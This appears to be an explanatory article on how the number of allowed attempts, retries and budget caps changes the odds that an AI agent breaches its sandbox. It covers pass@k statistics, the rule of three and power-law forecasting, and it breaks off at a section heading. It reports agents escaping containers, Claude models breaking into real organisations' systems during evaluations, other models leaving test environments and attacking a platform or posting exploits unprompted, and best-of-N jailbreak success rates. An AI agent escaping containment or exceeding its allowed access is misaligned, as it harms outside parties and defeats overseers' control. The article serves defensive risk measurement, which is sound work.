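# How the number of allowed attempts changes the odds that an AI agent breaches containment

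## What counts as an attempt, a breach and a cap

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. The model writes a command, software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Nobody can foresee every command, so developers usually run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can access. A containment breach occurs when an agent reaches files, machines, networks or other agents that its environment was meant to keep from it. The likelihood of a breach depends on the model, the sandbox, and how many attempts the model or its copies get.

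*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that shows the arrangement in its simplest form. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), give an agent a command line inside a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of the host machine's operating system. A file on the host holds a secret string. The agent is told that it is in a container and must get out and read the file, but not which weakness the researchers have planted. The host is itself a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. In the original experiments, each model got five runs at each task. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text, roughly a short word each, that a model reads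 and writes.

An attempt here is one of those runs, from a fresh start to success, failure or a cut-off. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". Inspect, the program UK AISI uses to run its tests, has an "attempts" option, but UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* describes it as counting the answers submitted during a single run. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Marchand and colleagues tested, submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run, and 94 in one of them, but each run still counts here as one attempt.

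A breach, likewise, depends on where the agent ends up, regardless of how it got there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, from misconfigurations, in which somebody left a way open. The distinction matters for repairs, but both count as breaches if the agent reaches a system that the sandbox should have kept it from.

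### Limits on one run and limits on many

UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect documentation, covers the limits that a tester can place on a single run. A step cap limits actions or turns (calls to the model), for example to 300 turns. A compute cap limits tokens or money, for example to 500,000 tokens or two dollars. The page also covers time limits. By default, Inspect counts every token, including the earlier conversation that the model rereads at each turn, so a long run uses up its token allowance faster and faster. A tester can choose to count only the tokens that the model writes, so the same token cap can allow quite different amounts of work depending on the counting method.

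When a run hits a limit, Inspect stops it and scores what the agent has done so far, nearly always as a failure. A recorded failure therefore means that the agent didn't succeed within the budget, which is a weaker claim than that it couldn't succeed at all.

Other limits apply to the collection of runs. A retry cap limits how many times a task may start afresh, and a limit on parallel workers sets how many runs can go on at once. UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference page for Inspect's functions, lists separate settings for repeats of a task, retries after an error and the number of parallel runs, none of which is determined by the per-run limits. Adding parallel workers does not by itself add attempts. Ten workers sharing a hundred attempts finish sooner than one worker would, which leaves less time for somebody to notice the early failures and step in.

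The last quantity is the total over all runs, which per-run caps do not limit. If a thousand copies each have a two-dollar cap, together they can spend two thousand dollars on searching. According to the documentation for Docker's agent software, its budget applies to a single session, and each new session starts with a fresh one. Helpers that an agent delegates work to share its session's budget. Docker also warns that restarting the server resets the counters. An operator who wants a lifetime limit has to track the total elsewhere.

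In the arithmetic that follows, step and compute caps affect p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while retry caps affect k, the number of attempts. A total budget affects both, since the same tokens can cover a few long attempts or many short ones.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose one attempt against one particular barrier succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If two attempts have no bearing on each other, both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The only alternative to "all fail" is "at least one succeeds", so the chance of that is

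1 − (1 − p)^k

Take p = 1%. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, which leaves 63% for at least one breach. Even odds come earlier, at 69 attempts, because 0.99^69 is just under one half. The same calculation for other values:

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
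| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 6,932 |

The figures repeat along the diagonals because, when p is small, the chance of at least one breach is close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product of k and p. Cutting p to a tenth therefore lets a sandbox face ten times as many attempts with about the same chance of a breach. To keep that chance below 1% over a thousand attempts, a defender needs p below roughly one in 100,000.

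The formula rests on three assumptions, and real agents strain all of them.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, but p depends on the model, its budget and the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which a single try by the same model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of success. Sandboxes presumably vary at least as much. Suppose half of an operator's sandboxes have a flaw that gives p = 2% and the other half have no flaw. The average p is 1%, but a hundred attempts against one sandbox picked at random have a 43% chance of breaching it, where the formula gives 63%. More attempts can never raise that chance above 50%. For an operator who runs agents in all of the sandboxes, the average instead understates the risk, because attempts against the flawed half succeed at twice the average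 rate.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that for a given task, the outcome of one does not affect another. This assumption can fail when attempts share a machine. An agent that changes a setting or crashes the host changes the odds for every other agent there. A defender who sees the first failure and fixes the vulnerability also changes those odds.

The formula also assumes that the agent starts attempt 50 knowing no more than it did at the start of attempt 1. If later attempts can read notes from earlier ones, p rises as the series goes on, the series becomes an adaptive search, and the table above understates the danger. Ordinary features can carry memory between attempts. With checkpointing switched on, UK AISI's Inspect retries a failed run by restoring the saved data and carrying on from where the run stopped, so the "retry" is really part of the first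 attempt.

### pass@k, and the chance that every attempt succeeds

Researchers usually test a model on a set of tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the set. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is over 98%.

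Which of the two matters depends on whether one good result is enough or every result must be good. A bank customer wants the agent to be right every time, while an attacker needs only one success and can ignore the failures. The defender of a sandbox is in the customer's position, because every attempt to breach it must fail. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

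A model's success rate per attempt can be very different from its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks with changing instructions. Grok 4.7 completed 36.5% of its attempts. It succeeded at least once on 22 of the 25 tasks, a pass@8 of 88%, but did not succeed all eight times on any task. GPT-6.1 Sol completed more of its attempts, 42.5%, but its pass@8 was only 56% because it failed every attempt at 11 tasks. It succeeded all eight times on five others. These are banking tasks, so they only illustrate how a model that looks weaker on a single attempt could get through more containment barriers when it can retry.

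The Sol figures also show that the single-task formula overestimates the success rate when given a benchmark average. If p were 42.5% on every task, pass@8 would be 99%, but the actual figure was 56%. Extra attempts don't help on tasks the model always solves, or on those it never solves within eight tries. Benchmark averages therefore rise more slowly than the curve for any one moderately hard task, often following a power law in k, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) observed on programming problems in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

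Estimating pass@k has a trap of its own, even for one task. Say ten attempts produced two successes and the tester wants pass@5. The obvious move is to take the observed rate, 20%, and compute 1 − 0.8^5, which is 67%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method comes out too low on average. Their estimator, for n attempts with c successes, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts. Eight attempts failed, and 56 of the 252 choices consist of failures only. So a random batch of five contains no success with probability 56/252, or 22%, and the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

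The two answers differ because the simple formula in effect draws five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can appear more than once in a batch. The estimator draws without replacement, and it is unbiased because any particular batch of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k and the estimator averages over all possible batches. The simple formula converges on the true value as n grows, but slowly, and Chen and colleagues still saw a gap when n was more than five times k. In their experiments, they drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

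On average over many tests, the shortcut makes a barrier look stronger than it is. The better estimator cannot by itself estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts actually made.

### What a clean record proves

If none of the n attempts succeeded, the estimator returns zero for every k up to n. The true probability may still be above zero, because a barrier with p = 1% withstands ten attempts about 90% of the time.

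After n clean runs, the upper bound on p is commonly set at the value that would give such a record a 5% chance, which is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three", because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on p is 1%. If p were 1%, another 300 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one breach. The same reasoning applies to any n, so at this level of confidence a clean record of n runs cannot exclude a p that would make a breach very likely in the next n runs. Supporting a claim that p is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

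Medical researchers have used the rule for decades in trials where no one had the side effect being studied. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of different ages, and the same holds for sandboxes. If the 300 clean runs cover ten configurations, with 30 runs each, the bound for any one of them is about 10%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets readers choose the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. With fewer than about 30 runs, the approximation is rough and it is better to solve the equation itself. Five failures in five attempts, the most possible for one model on one task in the original container tests, are compatible with a p as high as 45%.

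All this assumes that a successful breach would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported adverse effects to ask how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. Similar questions apply when no breaches are recorded for an AI agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that breaches can go undetected. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. No breaches had been on record before the review, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing either. The review missed a batch of transcripts, and SecurityWeek reported that the company later found a fourth incident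 in them, from January.

A bound obtained from short runs is weak evidence about long ones, because p depends on the budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a given token budget, such as 100,000 tokens, does not rule out a weakness. A lack of successes may also mean that the test was broken. Anthropic advises treating zero successes in a hundred attempts by a leading model as a sign that the task is probably faulty. Marchand and colleagues guarded against this by writing a working solution for every task and checking that it retrieved the secret string.

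### Trying and succeeding

In the container tests, the researchers tell the agent to get out. In ordinary use nobody does, so a breach requires the agent both to try to get past the boundary and to succeed. If the agent tries with probability q in a given run, and succeeds with probability s once it tries, then the probability of a breach in that run is p = q × s. "Trying" covers any action aimed at something beyond the boundary, whatever the agent believes that thing to be.

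The same sandbox can give very different odds of a breach, depending on how often the agent tries to escape. Suppose s is 20%. If the agent is instructed to escape, q is close to 1 and the chance of a breach passes 50% at the fourth attempt. If the same agent tries unprompted in one run out of 1,000, p falls to one in 5,000 and it takes about 3,500 runs to reach a 50% chance. A test that instructs the agent to escape measures s but not q. A clean record from ordinary work limits only their product, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox was strong or the agent had no reason to test it.

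Instructions also do not always raise q to 1. GPT-5.2 declined 4 of the 18 container tasks in its first response, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped issuing commands before its tokens ran out. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. So some of GPT-5.2's failures may reflect unwillingness more than inability, and a different prompt could turn them into successes.

Anthropic's three incidents are among the breaches that nobody asked for. The company started looking for them after OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to leave a test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had given Claude fictional targets to attack and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so s for reaching the internet was effectively 1. Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt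 to escape. Four of the six runs involved attacked the same organisation, which happened to share the fictional target's name. In those four, the agent had first had trouble reaching its intended target, which suggests that a model's q isn't fixed and can rise when the assigned task is blocked. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one often look for another way.

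A single run can contain both requested and unrequested behaviour. *How scary is Claude Mythos* recounts a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured sandbox, and the model succeeded. Futurism reported that it then posted about its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The escape is evidence about s, while the posting is evidence about what a model may do unprompted once it is out.

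Anthropic's guidance to outside testers includes a long, closely supervised rehearsal in which the model tries to break out of the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The rehearsal is long because the evaluation itself may take hundreds or thousands of runs. Twenty clean rehearsals would be too few, because s could still be 14%. If the model then tries to break out unprompted in one run out of a thousand, an evaluation of 5,000 runs could have even odds of a breach.

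## Repeated sampling on mathematics and code

Researchers have had models attempt mathematics and programming problems far more often than sandbox escapes, because the attempts are cheap and software can mark most of them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured "coverage", the share of problems solved at least once, which is the same quantity as pass@k.

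The experiment used five sets of problems. Two were sets of mathematical word problems, with 128 from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and 128 from the harder MATH. The third was 130 problems from MiniF2F in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The fourth was competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, consisted of real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To resolve an issue, a model had to edit the project's code so that the project's tests passed. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue, each a complete agent run with tools for finding and editing code. Attempts at the same problem were independent, since none could draw on another.

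DeepSeek's model resolved 15.9% of the GitHub issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, resolved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model resolved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% versus 26.7%) and cost less ($10.80 in total versus $51). At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts at one issue with DeepSeek's model cost $1.80.

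Some models solved almost no problems with one attempt but many more with repeated attempts. Gemma-2B's success rate on CodeContests rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The rate for Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Grading on MATH checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses may account for part of that rise. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but that model is much stronger than Pythia-160M, and the problems came from GSM8K, which is easier than MATH.

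All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. By the rule of three, 10,000 failures on a problem put p for that problem below about 0.03%, but don't show that it is zero.

Within a family of models, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had nearly the same shape, with better models' curves further to the left. Raising pass@k from one level to another therefore took about the same multiple of attempts for every model in the family. If the same pattern holds for sandbox escapes, replacing a model with a stronger one from the same family would have the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by some constant.

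### Retries with newer models

These models are long out of date. Current agents work on much longer tasks, and testers usually run only a few attempts at each.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, ran Qwen3.8-Max three times on each of 3,000 tasks. In each task, the agent sees some inputs and outputs of an existing program, often a scientific one, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't seen. It solved 22.8% of the tasks in the first round and 27.9% at least once across the three rounds. Of the 838 solved tasks, it solved 383 once, 326 twice and 129 all three times.

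In 20 of the 46 families of software, no attempt succeeded. Three failures at a single task are weak evidence that p is low, since they are compatible with a p as high as 63%. Families average about 65 tasks, so one with no successes has nearly 200 failures, which is stronger evidence and puts the family's average p below roughly 1.5%. That bound is rough, because many tasks in a family derive from the same program and Li and colleagues count missing runs as failures.

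How much a retry adds depends on how many tasks an agent passes on some attempts and fails on others. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports four attempts at each of 250 code-repair tasks. Four leading agents were within three points on pass@1, but their pass@4 ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest pass@4, passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, while Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest, passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66.

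Different models also solve different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks, and together they solved 226. Part of that gain comes from making twelve attempts instead of four. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, but never solved 17 that GPT-6 Astra did. Several models running in the same sandbox may therefore find more ways out than any one model's curve suggests.

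Retries do not always raise the success rate. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair software partly by looking at it on a screen and clicking through it. On 29 tasks involving games, GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% on the first attempt and 62.1% within three attempts. On 20 tasks involving mobile apps, Claude Fable 5 solved 40% on the first attempt and still 40% within three.

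An older test used a longer series of attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 in 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Pass@k grew more slowly than the logarithm of k and seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model on file brought the share of problems solved to 57%.

### Why the average falls more slowly than any single problem

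Brown and colleagues found that a power law fitted many of their curves, with the negative logarithm of pass@k falling as a power of k. When a model has solved most of the problems, this value is nearly equal to the share still unsolved (at a pass@k of 99%, it is 0.01005), so the power law describes how that share shrinks with more attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F.

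In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of succeeding, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. With p = 1%, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts it from 37% to about 0.004%. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the same increase only halves it. Schaeffer and colleagues checked both patterns on Brown's data for seven Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on individual problems fell exponentially, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

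The explanation is that p varies from problem to problem. Let f(p) be the density of p, so that the share of problems with p in a narrow interval is f(p) times the interval's width. The average failure after k attempts is then

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only the problems with very small p contribute. A problem with p = 10% withstands 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 10^(−46), so it might as well not be there. What matters is the shape of f near zero. Suppose that for small p

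f(p) ≈ C p^(a−1)

where C and a are positive constants. The share of problems with p below some small value x is then (C/a) x^a. A small a means that the set has many nearly impossible problems. With a = 1, a tenth as many problems have p below 0.01% as have p below 0.1%. With a = 0.3, half as many do.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which gives

F(k) ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(a−1) e^(−kp) dp

The upper limit can go from 1 to infinity because e^(−kp) is negligible long before p reaches 1. Now substitute u = kp, so that p = u/k and dp = du/k. The factor p^(a−1) contributes k^(−(a−1)) and dp contributes k^(−1), and together they make k^(−a):

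F(k) ≈ C k^(−a) ∫₀^∞ u^(a−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(a) k^(−a)

The remaining integral does not contain k. It is the gamma function Γ(a), which is constant for a given a, so average failure is proportional to k^(−a).

After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, which is proportional to (1/k)^a.

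Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law, the density must have this shape near zero, so the exponent of a measured curve can be used to learn about the hardest problems in the set. Without such a tail of very small p, failures fall faster than any power law, as they did in attack tests on Llama 3 8B, where every harmful request eventually worked.

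Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that so many sets of problems have this tail because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in a pattern as neat as a power law. Neither reason obviously applies to sandboxes. An operator's sandboxes may be close copies of one another, with nearly the same p. The average would then fall exponentially, and an operator who used the exponent from a benchmark would badly underestimate the risk of a long series of attempts.

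### Barriers with the same average and different odds

The simplest case to calculate exactly is a set of barriers whose p is spread uniformly from 0 to 1. Here f(p) = 1, so a = 1 and C = 1, and the approximation gives 1/k. The exact answer is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Half of the barriers withstand one attempt, 10% withstand nine, and 1% withstand 99. If every barrier had p = 50%, the same average, only 0.2% would withstand nine attempts.

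The difference arises because weak barriers fall early, leaving the strong ones. If a barrier has withstood k attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). The first attempt therefore succeeds half the time, while the hundredth, if the first 99 failed, succeeds about 1% of the time, even though no barrier has changed.

The earlier example, in which half of an operator's sandboxes have p = 2% and the other half have no flaw, behaves differently again. Its average failure is

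F(k) = ½ × 0.98^k + ½

After 100 attempts, 0.98^k is 0.133, so F is 0.566 and the chance of a breach is the 43% given earlier, not 63%. As k grows, the first term of F approaches zero and the second stays at 0.5, so the chance of a breach can't exceed 50%. F doesn't follow a power law, because half of the sandboxes have a p of exactly zero and no number of attempts will breach them.

The table compares three sets of barriers, each with an average p of 1%. Each entry is the chance of breaching a barrier picked at random.

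| How p varies | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every barrier | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Uniform between 0 and 2% | 9% | 57% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Half at 2%, half at 0 | 9% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

The rows are almost the same at ten attempts because, while k × p is small, each barrier's chance of being breached is close to k × p, and the average of that depends only on the average p. The rows start to differ once k gets near 1/p. An operator who tests each sandbox with ten attempts therefore could not easily determine whether a thousand attempts would breach half of the sandboxes or nearly all of them.

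In both mixed sets the simple formula comes out too high, and for independent attempts it always does. The reason is Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. For k of 2 or more, (1 − p)^k is convex in p: its graph bends upward, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the graph. For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Hence

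average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − average p)^k

The left side is the true average probability of failure, and the right side is the probability the simple formula gives. In the half-and-half example at 100 attempts, they are 0.566 and 0.366. Because the true value is never lower than the formula's, the formula never underestimates the average probability of success, and it is exact only if every barrier has the same p.

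The gap is large in real data, even after three attempts:

| Model and tasks | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Simple formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, GitHub issues | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, GitHub issues | 15.9% | 250 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reconstructing software | 15.8% | 3 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repairing games | 20.7% | 3 | 50% | 31% |
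| GPT-6 Astra, repairing games | 50.6% | 3 | 88% | 62% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol row shows how the gap arises. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, that model failed all three attempts on 20 of the 29 game tasks and succeeded at least twice on eight of the other nine. Half of its 18 successes were repeats on tasks it had already solved, which don't raise pass@3. The Qwen row is less clear evidence because Li and colleagues' three attempts were not quite interchangeable. The model's success rate fell from 22.8% in the first round to about 12% in the two later ones.

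The same variation in p has the opposite effect on the chance that every attempt succeeds. For one task, that chance is p^k, which is also convex, so using the average p gives an answer that is too low. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 16 models with five runs each on programming problems. With one shared p, the estimated share of problems solved in all five runs was off by about 34 percentage points. Letting p vary according to a two-parameter beta distribution reduced the error to about one point.

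Jensen's inequality means that the simple formula, if anything, overestimates the chance of a sandbox breach, but only when the attempts are independent and the barrier is picked at random. An operator's situation can differ from this in several ways.

Later attempts may build on earlier ones. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems in Lean, reports a pass@32 in which the 32 tries are successive turns of one repair process. Each turn starts from what the previous ones produced, so a later turn can be far more likely to succeed than the first. The simple formula can then greatly underestimate the chance of success, as it can for any adaptive search.

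An agent may also choose its target. If it can recognise the weakest of several barriers, the relevant p is the highest, not the average. An operator with many sandboxes usually cares whether any of them is breached, and in that case using the average p understates the risk instead of overstating it. For example, suppose an agent makes one attempt on each of two sandboxes, one with p = 50% and one with p = 0. The chance of at least one breach is 50%, but two attempts at the average p of 25% would give 44%. The difference nearly vanishes when p is small. With p of 2% and 0 and a hundred attempts on each, both calculations give about 87%.

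### Checking answers and noticing an escape

Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but someone who needs the answer still has to identify the correct attempt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the methods Brown and colleagues used to pick one final answer improved by at most about one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

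One of these methods was majority voting, which takes the most common answer. It can't benefit from rare successes, because a correct answer that turns up in 1% of attempts will lose to any mistake the model makes more often. The other methods used a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, and also levelled off at around 100 attempts.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. In the MATH example, the gap grew from 42 points to 57, so a user could not get most of the benefit of the extra attempts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues narrowed the gap by combining many unreliable checkers, weighting each by its estimated accuracy. This raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to an average of 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tasks,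 about the level of o3-mini, a stronger model. They then trained one small model to imitate the combination, which kept nearly all of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

The gap disappears when there is a reliable automatic checker. Lean reliably separates valid proofs from invalid ones, so a user can generate 10,000 proofs and keep the one that passes. Code is an intermediate case because the 56% on SWE-bench Lite relies on the benchmark's tests to identify the good patches, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab points out that a high pass@k on SWE-bench is useful only to a system that can select a correct patch from its candidates.

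Tests can also be wrong, and more attempts can make it more likely that a wrong answer passes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same patch. If a wrong patch passes by luck 1% of the time, 250 wrong patches have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success. Leaving out the affected issues gave similar results, so inconsistent tests don't explain the rise to 56%. In CodeContests, tests may instead reject correct programs. Of 122 problems, 35 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, so the measured pass@k there may be too low.

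An agent can escape from a sandbox without knowing which of its ideas is right, because it can try each one on the barrier itself, and any one that works is a breach. A user with 10,000 candidate answers to a mathematics problem, by contrast, has to choose one to hand in. In the container tests, DeepSeek-R1 could keep trying after many wrong strings. The agent doesn't have to realise that it has succeeded either. In the incidents that Anthropic found, Claude mistook real organisations for fictional targets and broke into their systems. The relevant figure for containment is therefore pass@k, which is 98% in the Llama example, rather than the 41%. A model can be dangerous in a sandbox even if its successes are too rare for a customer to find among thousands of failures.

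Selection matters again if a failed attempt has consequences for the agent. If an alarm cuts off the agent after its first wrong move, the agent has to pick its best plan in advance, much as the user has to pick one answer. This helps the defender, because an agent that can generate a good plan may still fail to recognise it. The protection depends on the alarm detecting the failure, and it weakens if the agent can rehearse on a copy of the sandbox or has a good checker for its own plans.

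## Predicting many attacks from a few

Testing a barrier with 10,000 attempts is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results of many attempts from a few. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Much of the same mathematics applies to containment breaches, because a jailbreak attacker can also retry easily and needs only one success.

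Hughes, Price and colleagues sent several models random variations of 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times per request (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024). When each request was sent once without variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them. With variation, the attack success rate (the share of requests that worked at least once) was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o's rate reached 89% after 10,000 attempts. Both models are long out of date, but the curves of success rate against number of attempts have become the standard test for forecasting methods.

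For many models, the curves roughly followed the same kind of power law that Brown and colleagues had found for mathematics and code:

−log(success rate) = a k^(−b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the left side is a straight line. For the two Claude figures, b is about 0.28, and extending the line gives 88% at 100,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues checked such forecasts by fitting lines to 1,000 attempts and predicting the results at 10,000, or at 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For the models with the highest final success rates, the forecasts were consistently too low.

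### Why a straight line misleads

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a line to the early part of a pass@k curve is bad statistics. Ordinary regression treats the points as separate measurements with equal noise, but these points all come from the same attempts, and the noise differs from point to point. If a task has two successes in ten attempts, for example, that one count determines the estimates of pass@1 through pass@10.

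A deeper problem is that a power law usually holds only once k is large, and the early points may follow a different slope. Suppose the share of unsolved tasks is

0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1

The first term makes up most of the unsolved share at first but soon shrinks to almost nothing, after which the unsolved tasks are mostly a small group of very hard ones. The unsolved share is 95% after one attempt and 13% after ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales gives 0.24% at 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%, about eleven times as high. More points between one and ten attempts would not improve the prediction much, because the hard tasks barely affect the curve in that range.

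In the tests by Kazdan and colleagues, straight-line forecasts often gave impossible success rates above 100%. But the formula they print for this method takes the logarithm of the success rate only once, while Hughes's formula takes it twice and can never exceed 100%. The tests may therefore understate how well Hughes's version performs.

### Fitting the difficulty of the tasks

The alternative is to estimate how p varies across tasks and calculate the curve from that. Kazdan and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

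f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The parameter α determines how many tasks are nearly impossible, and is the exponent a in the derivation of the power law above. A large β means few tasks are easy. When α = β = 1, the distribution is uniform.

If p has this distribution, the chance of exactly s successes in n attempts at a task picked at random is

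C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

The fitting procedure finds the α and β that make the observed counts across all tasks most likely. It uses counts because an observed rate of zero is much weaker evidence after ten attempts than after 1,000.

Kazdan and colleagues also change how attempts are divided among tasks. Their procedure always picks the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Whether an easy task has p = 25% or p = 75% makes no difference to a prediction of pass@1,000, since 1,000 attempts will solve it either way. For a simpler estimator, they derive that the ideal allocation gives the most attempts to tasks with p near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for a forecast at 1,000 attempts. A tester doesn't know p in advance, but the procedure approximates this allocation by moving on from tasks that already have successes.

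Kazdan's group tested the new method on records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They used small samples from these records to predict results at up to 1,000 attempts. They compared the method with an older one that sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues designed the older method to estimate the exponent, and Kazdan's group extended it to forecast pass@k. Its forecasts were consistently too low at large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

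In a simulation with 64 problems, p spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total, the true pass@1,000 was 99.9%. The older method was typically off by 17 percentage points. The new fit was off by 0.4 points when the attempts were divided equally among the problems, and by about 0.2 when they went to the hardest ones. The simulation favours the new method, though, because the uniform distribution is a special case of the beta distribution that the method assumes.

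### From 100 attempts to 1,000

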